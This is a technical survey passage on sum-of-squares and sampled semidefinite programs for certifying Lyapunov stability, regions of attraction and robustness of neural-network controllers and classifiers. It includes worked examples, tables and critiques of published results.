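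By the same count as above, this program needs 27 real samples. Bhat and Nguyen describe a rank test that uses products of monomials, but they compare the rank with n(n + 1)/2, where n is the number of states. With two states, the threshold is 3, so 11 samples pass easily.

The paper also prints the coefficients of V, so anyone can check the larger bound, 1.0098, at a single point. At x₁ = 1.72 and x₂ = 0.86, V is about 1.0022 and V̇ is about +0.0026. The sampled bound is therefore false, because V̇ should be negative wherever V < 1.0098. The smallest V found by searching along the curve V̇ = 0 is about 1.0005, which agrees with the multiplier program's 0.9998. With 11 samples and a 10-row matrix, the sampled program was close to the extreme case in which it just returns the smallest sampled V.

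The proof failed, but the error is small, and the system probably does converge from the states in question, since Bhat and Nguyen's simulations gave a ρ of 1.26. They also applied the method to the cart with one link and obtained a ρ of about 1.7, but they did not finish the multiplier version, so the two cannot be compared.

### Searching for V as well

All four programs need V in advance. LQR design produces a quadratic V along with the controller, but a much larger region may be verifiable with a different V. If the coefficients of V are also unknown, they multiply those of λ, and both IE and E become bilinear.

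Tedrake recommends alternating between two convex programs. The first fixes V and finds the best ρ and λ with program E. The user then divides V by ρ so that the proven region becomes V < 1. The second program fixes λ and looks for a new V = xᵀPx that makes this region larger. Maximising the region's volume is not convex, so the program minimises the trace of P instead. Apart from numerical errors, the alternation always keeps a valid certificate. It tends to converge within a few rounds but may not find the best V. Another approach replaces the products of unknowns with linear approximations around the current solution, solves the resulting convex program and repeats.

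Program S is hard to use in the alternation because it produces no λ for the second step. A new V also changes the set where V̇ = 0, so the old samples no longer lie on it. Shen and Tedrake leave the search for a good V to a separate project.

A convex program can also bound the region of attraction from outside, an approach that Tedrake credits to Henrion and Korda. It looks for a function B that is positive at the origin and never increases along any trajectory. A trajectory that starts where B is negative can then never reach the origin. There is no multiplier for the unknown B to multiply, so the program stays convex. For ẋ = −x + x³ one such function is

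B = 1 + k(2x² − x⁴), with Ḃ = −4kx²(1 − x²)²,

for any positive k. As k grows, B becomes negative for all |x| above a bound that approaches √2, about 1.41, while the true limit is 1. Polynomials of higher degree can bring the bound closer. An outer bound doesn't prove that any state is safe, but it shows how much a better V could still gain.

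## Proving stability when a network is the controller

When a network controls a physical system (the plant), the Lyapunov conditions must hold for the two together. The programs below therefore combine the network's encoding with the plant's dynamics and keep a multiplier for every constraint.

### One program for plant and network

In discrete time, the plant moves from state x to x⁺ = f(x, u), where f is a polynomial and u is the network's output. Let y contain the outputs of the hidden neurons. The encoding supplies inequalities gᵢ ≥ 0 and equations hⱼ = 0 in x, u and y. To compare V before and after a step, the program also needs a second copy of the network, with variables x⁺, u⁺ and y⁺. Korda searches for V and multipliers with

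V(x, u, y) − V(x⁺, u⁺, y⁺) − ‖x‖² = σ₀ + Σσᵢgᵢ + Σσᵢ⁺gᵢ⁺ + Σpⱼhⱼ + Σpⱼ⁺hⱼ⁺ + r·(x⁺ − f(x, u)).

The σ's are sums of squares, while the p's and the vector r can be any polynomials in the variables of both steps. A second identity of the same kind, with one copy of the network, ensures that V is nonnegative. Since V stays nonnegative and falls by at least ‖x‖² at each step, the sum of ‖x‖² along a trajectory cannot exceed the starting value of V, so x tends to zero. If V is also continuous as a function of the state, which a ReLU encoding ensures, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable.

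No unknown multiplies another unknown, so a single semidefinite program is enough. For a local proof, the user adds an inequality q(x) ≥ 0 that describes a region, with its own multiplier σ. The user has to fix the region in advance, because otherwise the unknown q would multiply the unknown σ.

In continuous time, the left-hand side becomes −∇V(x)·f(x, u), and one copy of the network is enough. V now depends only on x, because if it also depended on y, its derivative would include the rates of change of the neurons' outputs, which the encoding doesn't describe.

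### Why V should depend on the neurons

A one-neuron controller shows what the extra arguments of V contribute. The plant is x⁺ = −x/4 + u, with u = −(7/4)y and y = ReLU(x). A positive state x moves to −2x, and a negative state moves to −x/4. Every two steps halve the distance to the origin, so the system is stable.

No polynomial V(x) can prove it. Such a V would need a minimum at the origin, and close to it V − V(0) behaves like cx²ᵏ with c > 0. The step from x to −2x multiplies this by 4ᵏ, so V rises. Including the neuron solves the problem. V = 2x² + 7y² equals 9x² for positive x and 2x² for negative x, and

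V(x, y) − V(x⁺, y⁺) − x² = (7/8)(x − y + 2y⁺)² + (7/2)(y⁺)² + 28yy⁺ − 14y⁺(y⁺ − x⁺).

The third term is nonnegative because both outputs are, and the last is zero by the ReLU equation for the second step.

This certificate uses the product of two inequalities, y ≥ 0 and y⁺ ≥ 0, which Korda's program doesn't include. That program fails here if every term has degree at most two, because the multiplier of y ≥ 0 must then be a constant and contributes only a linear term. The network has no biases, so all the terms that matter are quadratic and the ReLU inequalities don't help. A certificate would therefore have to hold even if each neuron could output either 0 or its input z, regardless of sign. No such certificate exists, because the state doubles each time if y = x at every step. Detailleur and colleagues note that users can add products of inequalities to any of the conditions, though this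 makes the program larger.

### Large linear systems

Korda's numerical tests use this degree-two program on random linear plants with ReLU networks that have no biases. Each result below is for a separate system, and the times are for the solver alone on a laptop:

| States | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | one layer of 500 | 59 s |
| 30 | one layer of 200 | 59 s |
| 50 | one layer of 10 | 46 s |
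| 10 | 30 layers of 20 | 16 s |

With 50 states and 100 neurons, the modelling software took more than two hours just to set up the program. The proofs are global, so there is no region to measure.

The program certified every stable system in the tests, which Korda calls remarkable and cannot explain from theory. By the argument above, all of those systems are stable even if their neurons switch on or off regardless of the signs of their inputs. The tests therefore give little evidence of whether the program can certify controllers whose stability depends on when each neuron switches on.

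Korda also proves that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for all linear plants with ReLU controllers, even when all the weights are rational. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can reproduce a saturated linear system, for which the question was already known to be undecidable. So no formula can compute a degree that is always sufficient from the weights.

On a bounded region, a polynomial V(x) exists if some twice-differentiable function W satisfies W(x) ≥ ‖x‖² and falls by ‖x‖² at each step. Korda could not establish whether exponential stability, meaning convergence at a geometric rate, guarantees such a W. The one-neuron example shows that it doesn't. The system converges exponentially, but any such W would behave like a positive multiple of x² near the origin, so it would rise on the step from x to −2x.

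The same framework can bound how much the system amplifies a disturbance w. If V rises by at most γ‖w‖² minus the squared output, then the amplification factor is at most √γ.

### Nonlinear plants in continuous time

*Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) uses the continuous-time program. The user chooses a box of states and computes an interval for each neuron. The program then searches for a V(x) that decreases throughout the box. If it finds none, the user shrinks the box and tries again. As printed, the condition proves only V̇ ≤ 0, but a proof of convergence needs the strict inequality.

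A second program finds the largest level γ for which the set V ≤ γ fits inside the box. For each face, written as d(x) ≥ 0, it requires

‖x‖²ᵏ(V − γ) + p(x)d(x) to be SOS,

with an SOS multiplier p. Outside that face d is negative, so V must be at least γ.

Their first plant is the Duffing oscillator, a spring with a cubic restoring force. The controller has two layers of two ReLU neurons each. With a V of degree four and multipliers of degree two, they proved global asymptotic stability, although the plant is already stable without a controller. When they replaced the cubic force with a sector bound, they could verify only a disc of radius 0.2. The discrete-time program was too large to solve because putting a cubic step into a quartic V gives degree 12, whereas V̇ has degree six. By a rough count, with two states and four neurons, the full Gram matrix grows from 84 rows to 924.

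The second plant has three states and is unstable without control. The network has five layers of five tanh neurons, encoded with sector and slope bounds. On a cube with side length six, a quadratic V gives a region that the paper describes as a good approximation of the true region, which was found by exhaustive search.

The third is an inverted pendulum with a motor limited to 1 N m, again with five layers of five tanh neurons. A V of degree four meets the stability conditions on the box |θ| ≤ 0.3 and |θ̇| ≤ 1.4, where θ is the angle from upright in radians. The resulting region is clearly larger than those from an earlier method based on integral quadratic constraints. Newton and Papachristodoulou tried Korda's method on this pendulum but found no solution. With a quadratic V and a smaller box, they proved stability for every pendulum length between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. They show the regions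 only in plots and report no run times.

The pendulum result depends on how the program treats the motor limit. As printed, the program constrains the network's output to −1 ≤ u ≤ 1, so the proof doesn't cover states where the network outputs more torque than the motor can supply. The user would have to check separately that the certified region contains no such states, or encode the saturation function exactly.

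### Making the region an unknown

Before 2025, a local proof in discrete time took two steps. The user first found a V that decreased in a fixed region Q, then looked for the largest sublevel set of V inside Q. The first step doesn't account for the size of that sublevel set, so a larger Q may not lead to a larger certified region. The first step can even succeed for an unstable system, as in the earlier example of x⁺ = 2x.

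Detailleur and colleagues first give a new proof of when a solution proves stability. Suppose Q is closed and contains the origin, and no trajectory leaves it. If V is continuous and nonnegative and falls by ‖x‖² at each step, its only minimum in Q is at the origin, because a step from any other minimum would lower V further. In the unstable example, trajectories leave Q, so this result does not apply.

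They derive two new programs from this proof. The first restricts V to functions that are zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere:

V = m(Δ)ᵀQ₁m(Δ) + xᵀPx + S.

Here Δ is the difference between the variables and their equilibrium values, m contains monomials that vanish at Δ = 0, Q₁ has no negative eigenvalues and P has only positive ones. S consists of products of the network's inequalities and SOS multipliers, chosen so that S is zero at the equilibrium. Any solution proves local asymptotic stability, but finding a region still requires the second step.

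The other program makes the region itself an unknown, Q = {x : s(x) ≤ α}, where s is a sum of squares that is zero at the origin. An additional identity ensures that α − s(x⁺) is nonnegative whenever α − s(x) is, so trajectories stay in Q. Since α − s now multiplies unknown multipliers, the program is no longer convex, and the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Keep s fixed and find the largest α, together with V and all the multipliers.
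2. Keep the multipliers of α − s fixed and look for a new s and a larger α. A further constraint ensures that the new region contains the old one.

The starting region comes from a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linearised system. Every intermediate solution is a valid certificate. The region never shrinks, and it doesn't have to be a sublevel set of V.

They test the algorithm on the plant

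x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.1x₂, x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1 sat(u),

where no controller can bring back a state with |x₂| ≥ 2. The network has two layers of five ReLU neurons, plus two neurons that reproduce the saturation. It imitates a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at each time step. The program uses polynomials of degree six. With two states and two copies of twelve neurons, a full basis would need 3,654 rows, so the test uses a sparse selection of monomials.

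The algorithm stopped in its seventh round. The printed coefficients give a final region that has an area of about 3.0 and reaches |x₂| ≈ 1.075. The starting region fits inside a disc of area 0.31, so the area grew at least ninefold, although the user chose the small starting value of α. The final region is smaller than the set where the original predictive controller has a solution, but it includes some points outside that set.

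Detailleur and colleagues don't run the older two-step method on the same network, and they give no run times, so we don't know how much larger the new regions are or how much faster they are to compute. The algorithm does add a systematic way to enlarge the region without guessing a new Q each time.

The 2025 work also covers recurrent equilibrium networks, a class that includes many recurrent networks and networks whose neurons depend on one another in a loop. The program treats the network's internal state as part of the plant's state. As an example, the work uses a V of degree four to prove global stability for a mass on a spring with a damper, which also has only two states.

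### Finding out why the program failed

An infeasible program can mean that V has the wrong form, the multipliers have too low a degree, or the encoding is too loose. Two quick tests can narrow down the cause.

Simulating one step from many states in the region tests the form of V. Each step from x to x⁺ gives the condition V(x) − V(x⁺) ≥ ‖x‖², which is linear in the coefficients of V. A linear program can check whether any coefficients satisfy all these conditions along with V ≥ 0 at the sampled states. If none do, higher multiplier degrees can't help, and V needs a higher degree or the neurons' outputs as arguments. In the one-neuron example, a single sample rules out V = ax², because the step from 1 to −2 requires −3a ≥ 1, which makes a negative and violates V ≥ 0.

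A different test can show that the bound on tanh is too loose. If a neuron's input z lies between −b and b, the sector bound puts its output between αz and z, where α = tanh(b)/b. For b = 0.5 the factor α is 0.92, but for b = 3 it is only 0.33. The certificate must cover every behaviour the bound allows, including a network in which each neuron multiplies its input by α. If the plant is unstable with that linear network, no V of any degree will work. A smaller box or more sectors may help.

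The pendulum's sine term has the same problem. Newton and Papachristodoulou bound θ − sin θ between 0 and a multiple of θ, which allows sin θ = θ. The program must then prove stability against a gravity torque of 0.736θ N m. This torque exceeds the motor's limit of 1 N m at angles above 1.36 radians (78 degrees), so no certificate can include a state where the pendulum is at rest beyond that angle. The true torque never exceeds 0.736 N m, so the real motor could hold the pendulum at any angle. The sine and cosine substitution from the previous section removes this obstacle.

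If V exists but its certified region is much smaller than the set of states from which simulations converge, raising the degree of V may give its sublevel sets a better shape.

### Learned Lyapunov functions

Another approach trains the controller and V together and checks the result by splitting the state space into boxes. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues choose a box B and a level ρ. For every state x in B, the verifier α,β-CROWN must prove that either V(x) ≥ ρ, or the next state stays in B and V falls by at least a fixed fraction. This check needs no multipliers, and the plant doesn't have to be polynomial.

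The controllers have two to four layers of eight neurons. V is a network with layers of 16, 16 and 8 neurons for the systems with two states, and a quadratic function for the quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Training uses a gradient search to look for states that violate the condition.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the verifier's own bounds instead, so that the finished networks are easier to verify. They also pass the boxes from training to the verifier. They compare their results with those of Yang and colleagues:

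| System | Dimensions | Gradient search: volume | Time | Training on bounds: volume | Time | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 33 s | 505 | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 18.3 | 39 s | 20.8 | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | – | – | 1.35 | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 1.1 h | 54.4 | 49 s | 1% |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

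The last column gives the share of the box that the larger region fills, calculated from the published volumes. In the last system, the controller receives only distance measurements, and four of the eight dimensions are errors in its estimate of the state. The times cover only verification. Training on bounds took between two minutes and two hours.

Volume ratios exaggerate differences in high dimensions. For the quadrotor with lidar, the new region has 164 times the volume of the old one, which corresponds to being only 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The computation required also rises steeply with dimension. The verifier examined 12 boxes for the pendulum and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with lidar, and Shi and colleagues name the restriction to low-dimensional systems as their method's main limitation.

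Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, extend this approach to continuous time, where the verifier must also bound the gradient of V. They choose training samples using a theorem by Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction, and they enlarge the training box as trajectories leave it. They report regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of earlier ones, and verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a general-purpose solver for formulas over the real numbers. But their V need not be exactly zero at the equilibrium, so the proof excludes a small set around it and shows only that trajectories reach this set, not that they converge to the equilibrium.

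None of these works runs an SOS program and a box-splitting verifier on the same controller. The volumes aren't directly comparable either, because the plants differ and the learned methods also choose the controller. Splitting becomes computationally demanding as the number of states grows, while an SOS program does so as the number of neurons and the degree increase.

For a new controller on a nonlinear plant with up to about eight dimensions, training it together with V is the better choice, especially if the plant or its sensors have no polynomial description. An SOS program suits an already trained network with about a dozen neurons and a polynomial plant with two or three states. For a linear plant with dozens of states, Korda's quadratic program is worth trying first, since splitting a 50-dimensional box is infeasible. An SOS program is also the right choice for proving global stability,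 because a box-splitting verifier can only cover a bounded region.

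## Using sampled programs on neural networks

Shen and Tedrake test sampled programs only on examples without neural networks. Shen's thesis adds several experiments with networks, one of which uses a sampled program to verify a network controller.

### Recurrent networks with an algebraic sigmoid

The thesis studies recurrent networks with an internal state c. Shen treats this state as part of the system's state and looks for a region of attraction. She argues that verifying the network by treating each time step as another layer is impractical over long periods, because each step adds computation and loosens the bound for the next.

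Her networks use a simplified memory cell called JANET, with the update

c⁺ = ½(c + cτ₁ + τ₂ − τ₁τ₂),

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the outputs of two activation functions. With tanh, each activation needs up to five bounding constraints, so a network with ten cells has up to 100. The algebraic sigmoid z/√(1 + z²) needs only one equation and one inequality.

Networks with the algebraic sigmoid also have to learn well. Shen trained networks with 128 cells on four classification tasks and reports their accuracy in per cent:

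| Network | Handwritten digits | Digits, pixels permuted | Film reviews | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard memory cell, tanh | 98.9 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 85.4 |
| JANET, tanh | 98.3 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 87.9 |
| JANET, tanh replaced after training | 95.3 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 82.1 |
| JANET, replaced and retrained | 97.8 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 84.8 |

After retraining, the network with the algebraic sigmoid was better than the tanh version on film reviews and worse on the other three tasks, by at most 3.1 points. The networks she verified are much smaller, with eight or ten cells, and none is a classifier.

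In the first verification example, a network with ten cells learns to imitate a Van der Pol oscillator from one of its two state variables. The resulting region closely matches the oscillator's true region of attraction, but the proof covers only the network. In the second, a network with ten cells steers a point mass to the origin using only its current position. A linear controller would need memory or a velocity measurement to do this. The verified region extends beyond the square of starting states used in training. It is described as six-dimensional, which is not entirely consistent with the plant and the network having 12 state variables together.

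The third example is a satellite with six states, five of which the controller can measure. The controller has eight cells with the algebraic sigmoid. This is the example that uses a sampled program: the samples account for the equations, and an SOS multiplier accounts for each inequality τz ≥ 0. The only reported result is a plot of two slices through the verified region, with no matrix size, sample count or run time.

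The printed program for the satellite also contains two errors. It adds the inequality terms, which a valid proof has to subtract. Its sampled equations omit the condition that ΔV, the change in V over one step, is zero, although the preceding text includes this condition. The program as printed has no solution with ρ > 0, so Shen must have solved a different version.

A sample count would show whether the satellite result can be a proof. The satellite and its controller have 14 state variables, so the set where ΔV = 0 has 13 dimensions. A program of degree four, the lowest possible here, therefore needs at least C(17, 4) = 2,380 real samples, even if its basis contains only the state variables. Shen's published sample counts for the Pendubot and the larger carts were well below the number required, so the satellite result also remains unconfirmed.

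### SafetyNet

Despite its name, SafetyNet does not produce a neural network. It is a procedure in Shen's thesis that borrows training methods from deep learning to find a polynomial controller and a Lyapunov function that are easy to verify. The Lyapunov function is rational:

V = (δ‖x‖² + ‖Lₙφₙ(x)‖²)/(1 + ‖L_dφ_d(x)‖²),

where φₙ and φ_d contain monomials, δ is a small positive number, and the entries of the matrices Lₙ and L_d are free parameters. V is positive away from the origin whatever values training gives them. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts these parameters and the controller's coefficients to make the largest value of V̇/V among the training states as low as possible. This rewards fast convergence in the worst case. An SOS program then checks the result.

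This approach can be used when the usual alternation between V and the multipliers has no initial V to start from. For a car with a hand-designed controller, the linearised system was only marginally stable, so it did not provide a quadratic V. SafetyNet found a candidate V directly from the nonlinear dynamics.

For an inverted pendulum, SafetyNet learned the controller

u = 6.87 sin θ + 0.36(cos θ + 1) − 4.65θ̇

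from 10,000 states, along with a V of degree four. An SOS decomposition shows that V̇ is never positive, and a further argument extends this to convergence from almost every state. The task is easier than it may seem, because the controller can apply about 7 N m while gravity never exceeds 4.9 N m. Shen notes that a realistic controller would need a torque limit.

The most ambitious claim concerns the system

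ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂,

which converges to the origin from every state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function that proves it. SafetyNet found a rational V, and Shen reports that the numerator of −V̇ is a sum of squares, which she takes as a proof of global stability. However, a global proof also requires V to grow without bound in every direction. Otherwise, a trajectory could escape to infinity while V falls. Her printed V stays below 4.27 along the whole x₁-axis. It therefore proves convergence only from states with V below about 4.26, which on the x₂-axis means |x₂| below about 1.3.

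No other rational function would close this gap. A trajectory that starts at (k, k) passes through (eᵏ⁻¹, 1), so V has to be smaller at the second point than at the first. A rational V grows at most like a power of k at (k, k). If it were unbounded along the line x₂ = 1, it would grow at least in proportion to x₁ there, so its value at (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) would grow exponentially in k and exceed its value at (k, k) for large k. The thesis also mentions an earlier hand-designed V that contains a logarithm, which grows more slowly than any power.

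The following table shows the type of program behind each result:

| Example | Trained object | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol model | recurrent network, 10 cells | not named, but its multipliers suggest an ordinary program |
| Point mass | recurrent network, 10 cells | ordinary |
| Satellite | recurrent network, 8 cells | sampled, with multipliers for the inequalities |
| System with no polynomial V | rational V | ordinary |
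| Pendulum and path-tracking car | polynomial controller and V | not stated |
| Van der Pol oscillator and Pendubot | V only | sampled |

The last row refers to the region-of-attraction tests in the conference paper. The thesis says that SafetyNet produced the Lyapunov functions for those tests.

### What the samples have to cover

Shen does not work out what the sampling method requires of an ordinary feedforward network, and neither do Nezvadovitz and Rosen, whose later tests cover robust estimation and motion planning. The calculations below are derived from the definitions and have not been tested experimentally.

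Sampling points on a network's graph is easy, because running the network on any input gives values for all its neurons that satisfy every equation in the encoding. Such random points would be enough for a smooth parametrised variety, but they may not be for a ReLU network, because the equation y(y − z) = 0 allows both y = 0 and y = z. N neurons therefore give up to 2ᴺ flat pieces, one for each choice of which neurons are on. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons has 1,024 pieces, but its forward passes reach at most 56 of them, since ten lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions.

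The rank test of Cifuentes and Parrilo can therefore pass when the samples miss a piece that matters, as it did for the two parallel lines. For example, the claim x − y ≥ 0 is false for the single neuron y = ReLU(x), because at x = −1, y is 0 and x − y is −1. But if all the samples have x > 0, then x − y is 0 at each of them, and the program accepts F = 0 as a certificate.

Random inputs would expose this error quickly, because half of them are negative. As in testing, they are much less reliable for a neuron that rarely switches on. On the square −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.99) is positive for one input in 80,000. A thousand random inputs would all miss this region with a probability of almost 99 per cent. If the network multiplies this neuron's output by 1,000, the network's output reaches 10 in the corner, but samples that miss this region would support a proof that it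 never exceeds 0.

### Sampling the pieces on purpose

The user can avoid this problem by choosing which neurons are on instead of determining this from the input. To sample a given piece, the user picks a random input and computes the layers in order, setting y = z for each neuron chosen to be on and y = 0 for the rest. This takes no longer than a forward pass and works even if no real input produces that combination of on and off neurons.

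The user doesn't need to visit all 2ᴺ pieces. In a program of half-degree 2, every polynomial has degree at most four, and the ReLU equations remove all squares of neuron outputs. Each remaining term is a polynomial in the inputs times a product of at most four different outputs. If the whole polynomial is zero on the piece where every neuron is off, the part with no neuron outputs must be zero. If it is also zero on the piece where only neuron i is on, the part that contains only yᵢ must be zero. Repeating this step for sets of up to four neurons covers every term. The argument requires that, on each piece used, no neuron that is on has a weighted sum that is identically zero.

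For two inputs and ten neurons, this gives the following sample set:

| Neurons switched on | Number of pieces | Samples per piece | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 45 | 6 | 270 |
| 3 | 120 | 3 | 360 |
| 4 | 210 | 1 | 210 |
| **All** | **386** | | **955** |

The total number of samples is exactly D, which is 955 for this network rather than 1,820, the same reduction as in the quotient-ring program. No smaller set of real samples can be poised. The running example needs only 13 samples at half-degree 1: six with both neurons off, three with only the first on, three with only the second on, and one with both on.

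These samples include points that the network can't produce, such as one where a neuron is on even though its weighted sum is negative. The inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z rule those points out, so the sampled program keeps the SOS multipliers for these inequalities. The ReLU encoding that Shen suggests for future work omits y ≥ 0, so it would allow y = x for negative x. With these multipliers, the sampled program gives the same bound as the quotient-ring program, including 1 + √2 for the running example.

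Sampling a ReLU network doesn't shrink the program further, because the network's equations already form a Gröbner basis. But it does find relations that the ReLU equations don't imply, such as ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), which the user would otherwise have to add by hand.

A program that uses only the pieces the network reaches could be stronger. For y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(x − 1), the second neuron is never on while the first is off. On the three remaining pieces, y₂(x − y₁) = 0, which does not follow from the ReLU equations. A program built from samples of those pieces would include this relation automatically. But the user would first have to prove that the list of reachable pieces is complete, since one missing piece can make the result false.

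### Larger networks

The number of samples grows quickly even though most of the 2ᴺ pieces are unnecessary. With 10 inputs and 40 neurons at half-degree 2, D is 263,991, compared with 316,251 monomials. A dense D × D matrix takes more than 550 gigabytes.

Splitting the program by layers would help, because D is 126,125 for Newton and Papachristodoulou's network with two inputs and five layers of eight neurons. Nezvadovitz and Rosen's separator polynomials, which transfer terms between blocks, let each block have its own samples. If the outputs of a block's first layer are free inputs and the ReLU equations of its second layer are kept, the block needs 3,649 samples. Matching coefficients in the same block takes 4,845 equations, so the ReLU equations save about a quarter.

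Nezvadovitz and Rosen also offer the option of leaving the ReLU equations out of the sampled variety and giving them ordinary multipliers, which avoids the pieces altogether. If the network has no other equations, the samples then come from the whole space and the program returns to its original size. Their standard version uses the same basis for every multiplier, which raises the degree. With two inputs and ten neurons, it would need samples poised for degree six, and there are 18,564 monomials up to that degree. Smaller multipliers avoid this increase but may weaken the bound.

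### Smooth activations

For a network with the algebraic sigmoid, forward passes are safe samples under mild conditions. The equation y²(1 + z²) = z² has two real branches, the true output and its negative, but they belong to one irreducible complex curve. For one hidden layer, the whole variety is irreducible if no weighted sum is constant and no two weighted sums are equal or opposite. If two neurons had the same weighted sum, for example, their outputs would satisfy y₁² = y₂², which splits into y₁ = y₂ and y₁ = −y₂.

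Enough random samples from the true branch therefore determine a polynomial on the mirror branch as well. This prevents the kind of false proof seen with ReLU, but it also prevents proofs of some true claims. For example, yz ≥ 0 holds on the true branch but fails on the mirror branch, so no sum of squares can match yz at a poised set of samples. The user has to add yz ≥ 0 as an inequality with its own multiplier, as Shen did for the satellite.

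The algebraic sigmoid also reduces the program's size very little. Its equation has degree four, so each neuron removes only one monomial from a program of degree four. For two inputs and one layer of ten neurons with typical weights, D is 1,810 instead of 1,820, and the Gram matrix still has all 91 rows.

Polynomial activations suit sampling best. If y = z² for every neuron, the inputs parametrise the variety, so it is irreducible and has no mirror branch. Forward passes therefore provide all the samples needed, and the activations require no inequalities. With one hidden layer and two inputs, every basis polynomial of degree two in the network's variables has degree at most four in the inputs. The Gram matrix then has at most 15 rows and the program at most 45 equations, however many neurons the layer contains. A rational activation such as p(z)/q(z), with q always positive, also has a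 single branch, but it reduces the size of the program less.

### Distance to the decision boundary

The region-of-attraction program avoided a multiplier for the sublevel set by using only states where V̇ = 0. The same idea works for robustness. Let x̂ be a correctly classified input, and let M(x) be the score of its true label minus the score of a rival label, so that M(x̂) > 0. Suppose every input with M(x) = 0 is at a distance of at least r from x̂. Then the rival label cannot score as high as the true label at any input closer than r. If it did at some input x′, M would be zero somewhere on the line segment from x̂ to x′, at a point also closer than r, which contradicts the assumption.

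The program maximises ρ = r² subject to

‖x − x̂‖² − ρ = σ₀ + Σσᵢgᵢ wherever M = 0 and the network's equations hold.

The gᵢ are the network's inequalities, and the σᵢ are sums of squares. Since ρ isn't multiplied by another unknown, one convex program finds the largest radius that can be proved at the chosen degree. The usual robustness program fixes the radius and has to be solved again for each new value. The factor (xᵀx)ᵈ is also unnecessary, because x̂ is not on the boundary. The argument requires M to be continuous, so it fails for binary networks, whose outputs jump.

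Samples on the boundary are easy to find. Once the user chooses which ReLU neurons are on, M is a linear function of the inputs, so M = 0 is one linear equation. For an algebraic sigmoid, the user can search for a sign change of M along a random line.

Leaving out the inequalities makes σ₀ the only unknown sum of squares, but the resulting bound, while valid, is often useless. In the running example, take x̂ = (1, 0), where f = 2, and let M = f − 1. The closest input with f = 1 is (½, 0), so the true distance is ½. But the equations alone also allow the first neuron to be on and the second off at x̂, which gives f = x₁ + x₂ = 1 there. In the network, this formula applies only where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, which excludes x̂. Without the inequalities, x̂ therefore counts as a false boundary point at distance zero, and no certificate can prove a positive ρ.

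Restoring two inequalities gives the exact answer. When y₁ + y₂ = 1,

(x₁ − 1)² + x₂² − ¼ = (x₁ − ½)² + x₂² + ½(y₁ − x₁ − x₂) + ½(y₂ − x₁ + x₂).

Both bracketed terms with y are nonnegative by the ReLU inequalities, so every boundary point is at least ½ away from x̂.

The false boundary points become more of a problem as the network grows. With one hidden layer of 20 neurons, there are about a million ways to choose which neurons are on, and each gives its own value of M at x̂. For typical weights, at least one of these values is almost certain to be close to zero, which usually means that an extended piece of the boundary passes close to x̂. The algebraic sigmoid has the same problem because each neuron can take the true value or its negative. A useful bound therefore needs the inequality multipliers, which make up a large part of the program. The sampled form removes only the multipliers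 for the ball, the margin and the network's equations.

The result is also a Euclidean radius, while many robustness claims limit the change to each pixel. For an image with 784 pixels, a proven radius of r allows each pixel to change by r/28, since 28 is the square root of 784. The sum of fourth powers, Σ(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)⁴, fits the box formed by per-pixel limits more closely than the squared distance does. If the program proves that this sum is at least r⁴ on the boundary, each pixel can change by about r/5.3. However, the program then has degree four, so its Gram matrix needs rows for products of pixels, which means more than 300,000 rows for 784 pixels.

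## Checking that a numerical answer is a proof

When a solver reports that a semidefinite program is feasible, it has found matrices that meet the constraints up to a tolerance. A certificate has to meet them exactly, and the solver's matrices may violate them slightly, either because the two sides of the identity differ or because a Gram matrix has a small negative eigenvalue.

The form of the program determines which of these errors to expect. *Strictly feasible sum-of-squares solutions*, from the documentation of the Matlab optimisation toolbox YALMIP, describes two forms. In the first, the unknowns are the entries of the Gram matrix Q, and the coefficient equations are constraints. The computed Q typically satisfies these equations only approximately, so it represents a polynomial close to p. In the second, the software solves the coefficient equations beforehand and writes Q in terms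 of free parameters, like the λ in Parrilo's quartic. The identity then holds for every choice of parameters, but Q may have a negative eigenvalue, and then the answer is not a proof as it stands.

Numerical tolerances can let false claims through. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (Olucak and Cunis, 2026) presents a solver that searches for a Lyapunov function and its multipliers together. The solver measures how far a polynomial p is from being a sum of squares by finding the smallest r for which p + r·s is a sum of squares, where s is a fixed polynomial with a positive definite Gram matrix. It accepts p if r is at most 10⁻⁶. For example, the claim that 2x² + 2x + 1 is at least 0.500001 is false, because the polynomial equals 0.5 at x = −½. But with s = 1 + x², the smallest r is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, so the claim passes.

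Evaluating the polynomial at random points cannot replace an exact check. Motzkin's polynomial would pass at every point because it is nonnegative everywhere, but it is not a sum of squares. In Olucak and Cunis's comparison of three methods, a test with 1,000 points was the fastest and the least accurate.

### Comparing the smallest eigenvalue with the residual

Johan Löfberg published a simple test in 2009, to which YALMIP refers its users. Let Q have M rows, let r = p − mᵀQm be the residual, and let ε be the largest absolute value of its coefficients. If every monomial in r is a product of two entries of m, then p is a sum of squares whenever

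smallest eigenvalue of Q ≥ Mε.

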